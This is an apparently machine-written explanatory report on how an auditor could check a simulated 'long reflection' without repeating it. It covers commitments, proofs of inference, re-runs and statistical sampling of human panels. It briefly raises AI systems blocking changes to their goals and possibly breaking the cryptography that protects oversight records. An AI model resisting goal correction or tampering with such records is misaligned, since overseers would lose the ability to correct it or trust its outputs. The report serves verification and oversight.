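# Checking an AI-simulated long reflection without running it again

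## What a simulated long reflection is and why it cannot be checked by repeating it

A long reflection is a proposed period, lasting centuries or much longer, in which humanity would try to settle what is of value before taking irreversible steps. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, both leading figures in the effective altruism movement, gave the idea its present form between 2018 and 2022. In a simulated reflection, an AI system plays out the debate, or a compressed version of it, and reports the conclusion the debate would reach. Nobody has run one on that scale, but researchers have published designs that lead towards it. The main difficulty, already apparent in these designs, is that people who did not run the simulation would have to decide whether to believe its report, and they could not check it by holding centuries of debate themselves.

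### The long reflection and the case against it

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in *What is existential security*, lays out a three-phase strategy for humanity. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent disaster is low and stays low. The long reflection follows, and only then does humanity set about achieving its potential. MacAskill describes much the same period of reflection in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay critical of the plan, quotes his picture of a stable world, safe from calamity, whose inhabitants debate the nature of the good life for "many centuries" before they spread to the stars. He would also encourage cultural diversity and fairly free migration, since a person's decision to leave one society for another is some evidence about which serves that person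 better.

Suggested lengths for the long reflection range from centuries to millions of years. The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the idea is a mistake, quotes several in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021): "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, thousands or millions from Wei Dai, and perhaps a million from MacAskill. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints a 2018 interview in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. He argues that this is a small share of the time available. If humanity or its descendants may last for billions of years, 10,000 years is at most a hundred-thousandth of the whole, and a person would spend a larger share of their life choosing a career. These figures are poor forecasts of how long the work would take, and make most sense as the time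 it would be worth spending if the questions turn out to be that hard.

The proposal responds to a worry about moral error. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery. If he could be so wrong about something so important, people today are probably making equally serious mistakes, and it would be bad to build those mistakes into everything that comes after.

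AI succession means handing control of the future from humans to AI systems, which might eventually replace humans altogether. Whether to do this is close to an ideal question to reserve for a long reflection. A highly capable system in power could block any later attempt to change its goals, so the handover may be irreversible. The answer also depends on questions that philosophers have not settled, such as whether artificial minds have experiences and whether something of value is lost if no humans remain. MacAskill would let AI systems argue and offer new considerations while people make the judgments, perhaps with decisions transferred gradually over a very long time. In another interview that MichaelA reprints, he said that telling very clever AI systems to find out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do".

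Hanson objects that making everyone wait would require coordination so extensive that he thinks it would count as world government. In his account, irreversible change is ordinary. Within a few decades, many small local choices add up to changes so broad that they would be extremely hard to reverse, even where reversal is possible in principle. Preventing all such change for centuries would mean supervising nearly everything, which is a much larger task than stopping the few exceptional events that could lead to a nuclear war or a pandemic. He adds that people who grew up under such a regime might come to think a static world proper. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it in place, and the reflection might never finish.

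A second critic, Stocker, reaches a similar conclusion from incentives in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. A group that expects a large reward for being first to settle the galaxy has a reason to defect. Everyone else can see this, which makes waiting less valuable and gives them a reason to defect too. Only authoritarian institutions could stop the defections, and setting up such institutions is already the sort of momentous decision that the reflection was supposed to examine first.

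If a computer can work out in a few months where the debate would end, nobody has to freeze the world for centuries, and no world government has to enforce the freeze. Stocker considers simulation the best reply to his own argument. He calculates that the reflection might take days, since all human thinking to date comes to something like 10³⁶ operations and a planet-sized computer could in principle perform 10⁴² each second. He answers that humanity could go badly wrong in the time it takes to build such a machine, and that a reflection lasting days is no longer the long pause around which Ord arranges history. Neither answer shows that the computation would give a wrong result. Stocker raises a more damaging doubt later in his essay, where he questions whether moral philosophy improves simply because more intelligence goes into it for longer.

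*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* makes that doubt more specific by arguing that a society sheltered from commerce, war and engineering would lose a check on its reasoning. People who misunderstand the world fail at these activities, and without them ideas would spread because they flatter or intimidate. The argument is speculative about real societies, but it applies more strongly to simulated ones, whose members never have to grow food or live under the rules they vote for. Simulation removes most of Hanson's problem, though the world must still hold off while the machine runs and accept the verdict afterwards. But it creates a problem of trust, because humanity would not witness the debate as it would if it held the debate itself.

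### Proposals to compute a deliberation's result

The oldest precise proposal is Christiano (2012), *A formalization of indirect normativity*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "indirect normativity", which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines as specifying an AI's values by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, rather than writing the values down directly. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), turned this approach into a mathematical definition. In his proposal, the AI's task is to maximise a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Christiano did not write out the rule himself. He defined it as whatever a simulated person with an extremely long time to think would eventually conclude it should be.

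Such an AI need not run the reflection. The definition specifies a target, which the AI can estimate, just as a mathematician can hold a well-founded opinion about a conjecture without a proof. Christiano did not think the scheme was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. If the AI only estimates where the deliberation would end, anyone who wants to check the answer has no deliberation to read.

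In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Jan Leike (2023), then at OpenAI, observes that AI systems face a great many questions on which reasonable people with the same information disagree because they care about different things. Democracies have a good way to answer such questions, the mini-public, in which a small group of randomly chosen citizens study an issue, discuss it and decide. But a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, so nobody can convene one for each of millions of questions.

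His remedy, which he calls simulated deliberative democracy, has four steps. First, developers collect questions that depend on values, starting with those where chatbots' answers are disputed. Second, they pay people of varied backgrounds to deliberate on those questions, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record the discussions and outcomes. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views. Third, the developers train a language model to imitate each participant's contributions given that participant's background text. Fourth, for a new question, they run several copies of the model, each with a different background, let the copies deliberate, and combine the results by compromise or some form of vote.

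Leike proposes three ways to tell whether the imitation is good. The first is the standard training measure, but it rewards getting individual phrases right, which matters little here. The second is to have the human participants rate how well the model represents them. The third is to compare the simulated group's decision with that of a real mini-public on the same question, which he considers closest to what matters and also the most expensive. He wants developers to keep making such comparisons for as long as the system is in use, and he notes that they work only if the backgrounds belong to real people who could deliberate together. This method therefore cannot be used to check simulated citizens of a distant century.

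The two proposals also answer different questions. In the Future of Life Institute's 2018 interview *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill distinguishes the problem of getting AI to follow what people want from the problem of working out what people ought to want. He points out that a few hundred years ago, a perfect solution to the first problem would have served the wants of white men. Leike's design addresses the first problem, as he acknowledges. It represents the values of people alive now. When those values change, developers must record new deliberations and train again, so moral progress in the system can go no faster than moral progress outside it. Leike lists simulating people changing their minds as one of the technical weaknesses of 2023 models. He also sees a puzzle that better models alone will not remove. Simulated people should become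 better informed and more thoughtful without changing their values, but education tends to change people's values. A simulated long reflection would need to simulate the moral progress that Leike leaves to living people. He adds that important decisions should always involve humans, and he meant the simulation as a cheap approximation for other decisions.

### Agents, personas and sub-debates

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it is given. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. The software gives the model a task, carries out the action the model writes (such as a search, a message or a vote), adds the outcome to the text and runs the model again to get the next step. Notes that the software stores between steps serve as memory.

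A persona is a description that the software places before the conversation, so that the model continues as the person described would. Some personas are crude. *Democratic AI constitution round robin debate and synthesis* covers each political camp in a few sentences; one prompt begins "As a language model representing Environmentalists" and then lists what environmentalists emphasise. Leike prefers a page or two about one individual, because people within any demographic group hold very different views. With either kind of persona, twelve participants are usually one model given twelve descriptions. They may disagree as sharply as their descriptions require and still share all the model's blind spots.

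Centuries of argument would not fit in a single conversation, so a large simulation would have to be divided into sub-debates, each with a question, a set of participants and a packet of reading. The participants exchange arguments for some number of rounds. The software then records a result, such as a vote with the main reasons on each side, and adds it to the packets for later sub-debates. An early group might discuss whether an artificial mind can suffer. A later group could start from that finding when it discusses what humanity would owe to such minds, and a third could draw on both results to discuss whether such minds should inherit political power. As simulated decades pass, the software replaces old personas with new ones suited to the world that earlier results have produced. The final verdict therefore rests on a long chain of summaries, and most of the participants who shape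 it never see the arguments behind the summaries they read.

### An invented example

This report uses one invented case throughout. A developer simulates 300 years of reflection on whether humanity should hand its future to AI successors. The simulation consists of 200,000 sub-debates, about 670 per simulated year, with twelve participants each. It ends in a verdict of either "permit" or "postpone". An outside auditor must advise a government on whether to rely on the verdict. The auditor has the money for 300 human panels, each of which deliberates on the same question and materials as a chosen sub-debate. If each panel takes a different sub-debate, the panels cover 0.15 per cent of the sub-debates.

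### Why a second run would not settle the matter

The obvious check, repeating the whole reflection, is hopeless with living people. At $200,000 per group, towards the low end of Leike's range for a mini-public, 200,000 groups would cost $40 billion. Smaller panels would be cheaper, but their members would still be people of the present who had not lived through the 300 years.

Outsiders might be able to repeat the run by machine, but the more thorough the simulation, the harder this would be. Leike estimated in 2023 that a dollar bought tens of hours of simulated deliberation from a cheap model. If each of the 2.4 million seats in the invented run took ten hours, discussion alone would cost around a million dollars, which a government could easily afford. But few people would stake the future on discussion alone from a cheap model, and Leike warns that questions a short discussion cannot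 resolve may need a great deal of computation. If each participant's research and reasoning cost a thousand times as much, the run would cost about a billion dollars, and outsiders would also need access to the developer's model and to hardware on the developer's scale.

If someone paid for a second run with the same model, rules and random draws, it should reproduce the first word for word. That would confirm that the developer ran what it claimed to have run, but it would give no reason to think that real people would have reached the same verdict through argument. A second run with fresh random draws would be a little more informative. If it ended in "postpone" where the first ended in "permit", the auditor would learn that chance had decided the matter and that neither verdict deserves much weight. If the two agreed, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but every fault built into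 the model would remain. Leike warns that language models carry stereotypes from their training text and may perform poorly on unusual opinions. If a model makes its personas give way too readily to a confident majority, it will do so 200,000 times in each run, and the matching verdicts will look like confirmation.

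## Stating the claim to be checked and fixing the record

An exact repeat of the invented run would confirm what the developer ran but not how real people would have argued, so an auditor has to distinguish several properties. Execution fidelity means that the declared models, rules and inputs produced the reported record. Local fidelity means that a single sub-debate ends as one would expect a comparable group of real people to end it. Overall fidelity means that the real human process would probably have reached the same final verdict. A verdict could meet all three conditions and still be wrong, since real people might argue in good faith for 300 years and reach a wrong conclusion.

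### How the properties come apart

If the developer runs exactly the model and rules it announced, execution fidelity is perfect, but local fidelity can still fail. For example, a persona outvoted ten to two might always change sides, where a real person would often hold out. Local fidelity would then fail in every sub-debate that opens with a lopsided vote.

Suppose instead that the developer announced an expensive model and secretly used a cheaper one for half of the sub-debates. If the cheaper model imitates human groups equally well, the run still has local fidelity but lacks execution fidelity. The auditor should still care, because a developer who misreports one part of a run may have misreported others.

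Faithful sub-debates can also produce an unfaithful verdict. Suppose each simulated decade starts from the opinions at the end of the previous one, and the model moves opinion one percentage point too far towards AI successors each decade. Nobody would notice a one-point error by comparing a single sub-debate with a single human group, but over 30 decades it could turn 40 per cent support into 70 per cent and change the verdict from "postpone" to "permit". The scheduling rules could also distort the verdict. If they never schedule a debate on what happens to people who refuse to live under AI successors, every debate in the record may be lifelike, yet real people would have held a different set of debates.

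Errors can also cancel. Personas that exaggerate hopes and fears about AI successors equally would fail a comparison with human groups in many sub-debates, but might still reach the same verdict as humanity. Humanity might also choose "permit" only because people wrongly concluded that the successors have experiences, and a simulation with perfect overall fidelity would reproduce that mistake.

Small experiments already show some of these separations. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in the role of Korean citizens. They concluded that producing a plausible discussion, representing public opinion and reproducing how discussion changes it are distinct capabilities, so success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

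### Why the claim has to concern a distribution

Overall fidelity requires a single human verdict to match, and there may not be one. Where a real deliberation ends up depends partly on who takes part, who speaks first and which topic comes up in which decade. Early results then change what later groups read and take for granted. If humanity could live through the same 300 years a hundred times from the same starting point, it might end in "permit" 70 times and "postpone" 30 times. "This is what humanity would conclude" would then be neither true nor false, and a true statement would have to give both frequencies.

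A perfectly faithful simulation of such a process would end in "postpone" 30 per cent of the time, and two such simulations would contradict each other 42 per cent of the time. We can therefore learn little about the frequencies from one run. A thorough simulation might cost a billion dollars. At that price, twenty runs would cost $20 billion and still leave the estimate uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction.

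Even many runs would help only if simulated histories varied as much as real ones, and some evidence suggests they vary too little. In one experiment, Jang and colleagues put six personas in each simulated room. Some rooms began with everyone on one side of a policy question, some with everyone on the other side, and some evenly split. On six of seven questions, the rooms ended close together wherever they had started, sometimes with a majority for a position that nobody had held at the start. On five of the seven questions, the share of the real population holding each view fell outside the range of the rooms' final results. A survey of people who have not deliberated is an imperfect standard for groups that have, but the result is a reason for caution about unanimous runs. A developer whose twenty runs all ended in "permit" might report near certainty when the runs agreed only because the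 model pulls them toward the same answer.

Nobody can compute 300 years of human thought exactly, so any simulator can only approximate it. One objection to Christiano's scheme, in which an AI pursues whatever a very long deliberation would conclude, is that nobody has specified what counts as a valid approximate prediction of that deliberation. A temperature forecast of 20 degrees is closer to 21 than to 30, but moral conclusions have no agreed scale, so it is unclear whether "permit after a century of trials" is closer to "permit" or to "postpone". Choosing a scale requires deciding which differences between verdicts matter most, which is a large part of what the reflection was supposed to settle.

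A defender of the scheme can reply that the AI does not need a single best guess. It can assign a probability to each conclusion the deliberation might reach and choose the action that does best on average. An AI could coherently be told to do this, but its probabilities would be hard to audit. People test a forecaster's probabilities by comparing them with what happens, and nobody will observe the outcome of a deliberation that never takes place. The invented example avoids part of the problem by allowing only two verdicts, so only the probability of "permit" can be wrong. But it leaves out every conditional or intermediate answer that people might have preferred.

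### A claim an auditor could use

A usable claim specifies the starting point, the rules, the quantity that the developer is estimating and the error it allows. For the invented case it might read:

> If the human population of 1 January 2030 had begun a reflection with the reading list, institutions and voting rules in the deposited file, and had continued it for 300 years, the probability that it would have ended in "permit" is between 60 and 80 per cent. The deposited models, rules and seeds produced all 200,000 records. In at least nine out of ten sub-debates, simulated support for the proposal under discussion is within 15 percentage points of average support among human panels given the same question and materials. If the auditor's tests reject any of these statements, the developer will withdraw the verdict.

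The figures are only illustrations. One vote among twelve participants is worth about eight points, so a 15-point margin allows a difference of one vote but not two. It is more important that the developer publish the margin before anyone convenes a panel, because someone who already knows that the panels differed from the simulation by 14 points can always find a reason to allow 15. Sampling statistics determine how many panels a fair test needs.

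The auditor can directly test the statements about records and sub-debates. The government wants to know whether the probability of "permit" lies between 60 and 80 per cent, but no experiment can test that statement. Only an argument that connects the sub-debates to the verdict can support it.

### Whether the simulator ought to agree with people

A defender of simulated reflection could reject fidelity as the standard. People would reflect for centuries to reason better than they do now, so a simulator that reasons better should sometimes disagree with a panel of living people. An auditor in 1750 who checked a simulated debate about slavery against panels of plantation owners would have failed the simulation if it condemned slavery.

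The example is fair, but it replaces the developer's claim with a different one. "Humanity would probably conclude this" is a prediction about people, whereas "This is the better conclusion" is a moral claim that a comparison with people can neither confirm nor refute. Jang and colleagues draw a similar line between judging a simulated deliberation descriptively, by its resemblance to what people do, and judging it normatively, by its closeness to an ideal of balanced and reasoned exchange. They also explain why results from other multi-agent debates do not carry over to deliberation. Researchers can test whether agreement goes with being right when AI systems debate a question with a checkable answer, but deliberation has no such answer.

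A developer that claims superior reasoning should therefore provide different evidence. It could publish the arguments for people to examine, or show that the simulator does well on difficult questions whose answers are known. It could also give human panels the simulator's arguments and more time, and see whether the panels move towards the simulator's conclusion. If they do, the explanation could be better reasoning or skilful persuasion. The test would provide stronger evidence if an equally capable system had argued the opposite case to the same panels.

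The developer should say which claim it is making before the tests begin. Otherwise it can treat agreement with the panels as fidelity and disagreement as wisdom, and no result would count against the simulator.

### What goes into the record

Before the simulation starts, the developer fixes in the record the initial reading packets, the persona descriptions, the rules that schedule sub-debates and the instructions for writing summaries. The record must also identify the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that determine its output. A product name is not enough, because a provider can change what runs behind it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways this can happen, including a smaller model, less precise arithmetic, a shortened context, different hidden instructions and a stored answer to a similar earlier question. Customers cannot reliably detect these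 changes from the text they receive.

The random seed should come from outside the developer, for instance from a public lottery held after the developer has fixed everything else. A seed is the starting value from which software generates random numbers. The software uses those numbers to pick each token (a word or part of a word) according to the probabilities the language model assigns, so the same seed should give the same picks. A developer that chooses its own seeds can run the reflection several times and publish the run it likes. If "permit" had only a 30 per cent chance in each run, ten attempts would produce at least one "permit" 97 per cent of the time. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) includes the same precaution in a system for proving what a language model did, by making the seed depend on a number that the customer supplies. Even with an outside seed, a developer can still experiment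 beforehand and adjust the rules until most runs favour "permit".

During the run, the software stores each sub-debate's packet, personas and seed, the full transcript, any searches with their results, the votes, and the summary it passes onward. Summaries need particular care because one that omits the minority's best reason can redirect the next fifty simulated years, even if every transcript looks normal. Each record should also list the earlier summaries in its packet, so that an auditor can trace a late conclusion back to the groups that first reached it.

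Finally, the developer commits to the record, which means publishing something short that makes later alterations detectable. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes. Changing even one comma produces a very different fingerprint, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

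A Merkle tree condenses the fingerprints of many files into one. The software hashes each of the 200,000 records, joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint, called the root, remains after 18 rounds. The developer publishes the root. When the auditor later requests a record, the developer supplies it with the 18 fingerprints needed to recompute the root, which take up less than 600 bytes. The auditor repeats the 18 hashes and compares the result with the published root. If the developer has changed a word of the record, the two will differ. Song's design also mixes a secret random number into each file before hashing, so that outsiders cannot confirm guesses about records they have not seen.

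The developer must publish the root before anyone draws the sample, and must not be able to predict the draw. A developer who knew the sample in advance would need to tidy up only 300 of the 200,000 records.

For text, the developer could also use a simpler safeguard and give complete copies to the auditor and several other institutions before the draw. If each of the 2.4 million seats produced 10,000 words, the transcripts would take up roughly 150 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The Merkle tree is most useful when the developer wants to keep most of the record private, or when many parties need to confirm that they hold the same copy.

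Physical copies would also protect the record from the AI system itself, since a system able to simulate centuries of philosophy might also be able to break the cryptography that guards against undetected changes. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that researchers using one of its models had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a deliberately shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither HAWK nor AES is a hash function, and neither attack affected a system in use. Guan, Kalai and colleagues nevertheless question, in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), whether the oversight of AI should rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions, including the assumption that nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint.

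### Checking that the run took place as declared

A commitment shows only that the record has not changed since publication. A developer could write 200,000 fictional transcripts and commit to those. To establish execution fidelity, somebody has to show that the model produced the record.

The most direct check is to re-run random slices. Each record contains everything its sub-debate started from, so an auditor with access to the model can re-run a sub-debate from simulated year 240 without simulating the earlier years. The auditor loads the committed weights, packet and seed, and compares the new transcript and summary with the recorded ones. If the whole run cost $1 billion, the average sub-debate cost $5,000, and re-running 300 would cost $1.5 million. If the developer had falsified 1 per cent of the records, 300 random re-runs would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least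 one false record. But they would probably miss a single false record, and changing the last sub-debate might change the verdict. The auditor should therefore always re-run the final sub-debates and any whose summaries reached many later groups.

Re-runs often fail to match even when everyone is honest. *LLM-42* (2026) traces this to floating-point arithmetic. A computer rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can change with the hardware and with the number of requests a server handles together. The difference is usually too small to matter, but occasionally it changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. One changed token alters everything the model writes afterwards, as Solberg notes, so the mismatch between transcripts would look just like tampering.

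One remedy is to make the computation repeatable. *LLM-42* describes a system that generates text in the usual fast way and then replays it in blocks of fixed size, which forces the additions into a consistent order. It releases the tokens that match the replay and regenerates the rest. A developer would have to adopt such a system before the simulation began. Another remedy is to accept small numerical differences. According to Song, methods that re-run a model with the same seed, such as *DiFR* (2025), work well when the checker has the weights, the complete context and the seed. Customers of a commercial AI service never have these, but an auditor with the full record and access to the model would.

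If a second organisation is willing to repeat the entire run, it and the developer can settle any disagreement through refereed delegation, a method from the cryptographers Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum. Both parties perform the same computation and store a fingerprint of its state after every step. If their final answers differ, a referee compares their fingerprints from the midpoint. If these match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. The referee then repeats the process within that half. With 200,000 sub-debates in a fixed order, the referee needs 18 such comparisons to find the first one on which the parties disagree. The referee then continues inside that sub-debate until a single small calculation is in dispute, and performs it to see who was wrong.

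*Verde* (2025) adapts this procedure to neural networks. It narrows a dispute first to one step of training or inference (running a trained model), then to one mathematical operation within that step. It also introduces a library of operations that give identical results on different hardware, since honest parties with different machines would otherwise appear to disagree. The procedure takes at least twice as much computation as the original run, because two parties perform that run, and *Verde* estimates the total at less than ten times as much.

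The referee does very little work, but a full repeat of the invented run would cost another billion dollars or more. The method also needs at least one honest party. If the developer and the challenger altered the same result in the same way, there would be no dispute for the referee to settle. Refereed delegation is most practical here as a follow-up to the random re-runs. When the auditor's version of a sub-debate differs from the developer's, a third party can find the exact calculation at fault without repeating the sub-debate.

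### Proofs of model inference

Re-running and refereed delegation both require someone outside the developer to have the weights, which companies guard closely. A proof of inference removes that requirement. The developer commits to the weights and then produces a cryptographic proof that those weights generated a particular output from a particular input. The checker needs the commitment, the input, the output and the proof.

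Until recently such proofs were far too slow for a large simulation. *DiFR* cites a 2024 system that took 986 seconds to prepare commitments and then 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days of preparation and about 18 days of proving.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its speed as about 110 tokens per second on one high-end graphics processor with a 400-billion-parameter model. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and does not reveal the model's weights. An ordinary computer can check it in about 20 seconds. Proving takes roughly 72 times as much processor time as a standard system needs to process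 the same text, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The developers proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but they do not guarantee that the fast software fully matches the protocol.

FlashProve could not yet cover a sub-debate. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, about 750 words, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), and the reading packet alone would exceed that. FlashProve also assumes that the model always picks its most probable token, whereas a simulated deliberation would normally involve chance. Solberg adds that a reply cut short still passes as a valid shorter reply. A sub-debate that passed the check could therefore be missing an argument.

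Solberg's own system, Sable, comes closer to what an auditor needs. It proves a complete reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped, over contexts up to 16,384 tokens. With models of around 30 billion parameters, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text, and a request of 4,096 tokens cost 6.4 cents. The proofs are large (106 to 477 mebibytes) and leak information about the weights, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

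Both systems avoid the rounding problem by replacing the model with a whole-number version, which always gives the same result. The replacement behaves differently from the original. Solberg found that for one model the two versions agreed on the most probable next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the most probable choices of FlashProve's whole-number model throughout. This difference would be a serious obstacle for a company already serving millions of customers, but a simulated reflection has no existing service to match, so its developer could run the whole-number version from the start. Any loss of quality would then be present in the sub-debates that human panels test.

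Other designs need less computation because they check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes committing to all the intermediate values and then revealing those along a sampled path through the network. For a model of 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, against 388 seconds for a full proof with an earlier system. Song also samples, and checks ordinary floating-point arithmetic within a stated tolerance, so the developer would not need a whole-number model. These designs give a weaker guarantee. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the work of proving grows roughly in proportion. Song's limits are suited to detecting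 a provider who saves money by substituting a cheaper model, but someone trying to steer a moral verdict might need to change only a few sentences.

If Solberg's ratio held for much larger models, which nobody has shown, proving all of a billion-dollar run would cost $41 billion to $50 billion. Proving 300 sampled sub-debates would cost about $60 million to $75 million, against $1.5 million for re-running them. It would be cheaper for the developer to let the auditor re-run the samples under supervision on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave the building. A more modest aim is to prove only the model's identity, which would at least assure the auditor that the model under test is the one in the record. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes this kind of proof as technically tractable with current methods.

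All these proofs concern calculations in which every step can be inspected. Song notes that they do not establish the truth of information a model retrieves with outside tools, so a sub-debate built on a false search result could pass. They also cannot show that a human group would have agreed with the simulated one. Guan and colleagues point out that standard proof systems do not extend to computations that rely on human judgment, because nobody can write that judgment out as a sequence of steps to verify.

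## Putting sampled sub-debates to human panels

Evidence about how people would have argued has to come from people, so the auditor gives panels of living people the same questions and reading as a random sample of the recorded sub-debates, then compares the results. This tests local fidelity, or how closely individual sub-debates match what people would have argued. Good results in the sample may not support the final verdict, because later sub-debates build on earlier ones.

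### From the draw to the comparison

Once the developer has published the root of the record, the auditor draws the sample by public lottery. The 200,000 committed records then form a finite population with a complete list of members. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of research that uses language models in place of human subjects, suggests that most tests of simulated people are in a weaker position. It finds that researchers often show that a model matches people in one setting and then assume that it does in related ones. Random sampling from a defined population removes the need for that assumption and gives a sound estimate of the model's accuracy across the whole population, even if the model has memorised some of the material.

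If every record had the same chance of selection, most panels would work on sub-debates that had little influence. The auditor can use the earlier summaries listed in each record to count how many later groups a given summary reached, directly or through other summaries. Suppose 2,000 of the sub-debates account for most of this influence. A uniform draw of 300 would include about three of them. The auditor could instead reserve 100 panels for these 2,000 and use the other 200 for the remaining sub-debates, spread evenly over the simulated decades. Each of the 100 panels would then represent 20 sub-debates and each of the 200 would represent 990, so the auditor would have to weight the results accordingly in any overall average.

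Next the auditor recruits twelve people per panel by lottery, pays them, and gives them the packet that the personas received, with enough time to read it. Deliberative polls offer a tested format, in which organizers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to learn about and discuss an issue, and survey them again. The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* describes how eight electric utilities used these polls in the 1990s. Customers met in groups of 12 to 20 with a trained moderator and questioned experts with a range of views. Some of the experts and moderators were utility representatives, but an auditor should keep the developer's staff out of both roles.

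The panel and its moderator must not know how the simulated group voted. The packet omits that result, but panel members may well have read in the news that the simulation ended in "permit". The best protection is for the developer to keep the verdict secret until the last panel has voted. The published root already prevents any change in the meantime.

The auditor compares the simulated and human results by a rule published before the first panel met. The rule states what counts as a mismatch, how to treat ties and panels that break up early, and how many mismatches the simulator may have before it fails. Comparing votes is not enough because later groups read the summary, so independent readers should also check whether the simulated summary contains the reasons that mattered to the human panel.

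### What a clean sample would establish

Assume for now that a panel always exposes an unfaithful sub-debate and never faults a faithful one. If a share ε of the sub-debates is unfaithful, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − ε, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − ε)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)^n

If 1 per cent of the sub-debates are unfaithful and the audit samples 300 at random, the chance that the sample contains no unfaithful ones is 0.99^300, or 0.049. The audit would therefore catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

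The same expression limits what a clean result can establish. Suppose all 300 panels match. To find the largest ε that would still give this result at least a 5 per cent chance, the auditor solves (1 − ε)^n = 0.05. For small ε the left side is close to e^(−εn), which equals 0.05 when εn is about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 operations. For 300 panels the limit is 1 per cent, so a perfect score is still compatible with about 2,000 unfaithful sub-debates among the 200,000.

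Lowering that limit is expensive. To be equally confident that no more than 20 sub-debates were unfaithful, the auditor would need about 28,000 clean panels, which would cost $5.6 billion at $200,000 each. It makes more sense to concentrate panels where errors would do most harm. With the stratified draw, 100 clean panels on the 2,000 influential sub-debates limit the unfaithful ones among them to about 60. The other 200 panels, if clean, give a limit of about 3,000 among the rest. The auditor accepts this looser limit on minor sub-debates to get a useful one on those that steered the simulated history.

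### The noise ceiling

Real panels do not behave as that calculation assumes, because two groups of twelve people given the same question and reading will sometimes reach opposite results by chance. Suppose this happens 15 per cent of the time, which puts the noise ceiling at 85 per cent agreement. A faithful simulator behaves like one more human group, so it should also disagree with a human panel 15 per cent of the time, or with about 45 panels in a sample of 300.

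The auditor therefore has to test whether disagreement exceeds 15 per cent. Let p₀ be the rate for a faithful simulator and p₁ the higher rate that the auditor wants to detect. The standard approximation for the number of panels is

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The constant 1.645 limits the chance of failing a faithful simulator to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an unfaithful one (80 per cent power). For an excess of 10 points, p₁ is 0.25 and the formula gives (0.587 + 0.364)² ÷ 0.01, or about 90 panels. For an excess of 1 point, p₁ is 0.16 and the formula gives (0.587 + 0.309)² ÷ 0.0001, or about 8,000 panels. These would cost $1.6 billion, more than the simulation itself. With 300 panels, the auditor would fail the simulator at 56 or more disagreements and have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an excess of about 5 points.

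Even a small excess of disagreement can represent many bad sub-debates. If human panels contradict a faithful result 15 per cent of the time, they will contradict the opposite result 85 per cent of the time. A simulator that reverses 1 per cent of all results therefore raises the overall disagreement rate by only 0.7 percentage points. The table shows how quickly noise weakens the audit. Its last row uses a disagreement rate of 37 per cent, which matches the inconsistency of the online juries described below.

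| How often two human panels disagree | Share of reversed results that 300 panels would probably detect | Panels needed to detect 1 per cent reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.5 per cent | about 160 |
| 15 per cent | 8 per cent | about 16,000 |
| 37 per cent | 27 per cent | about 213,000 |

("Probably" means with 80 per cent power.)

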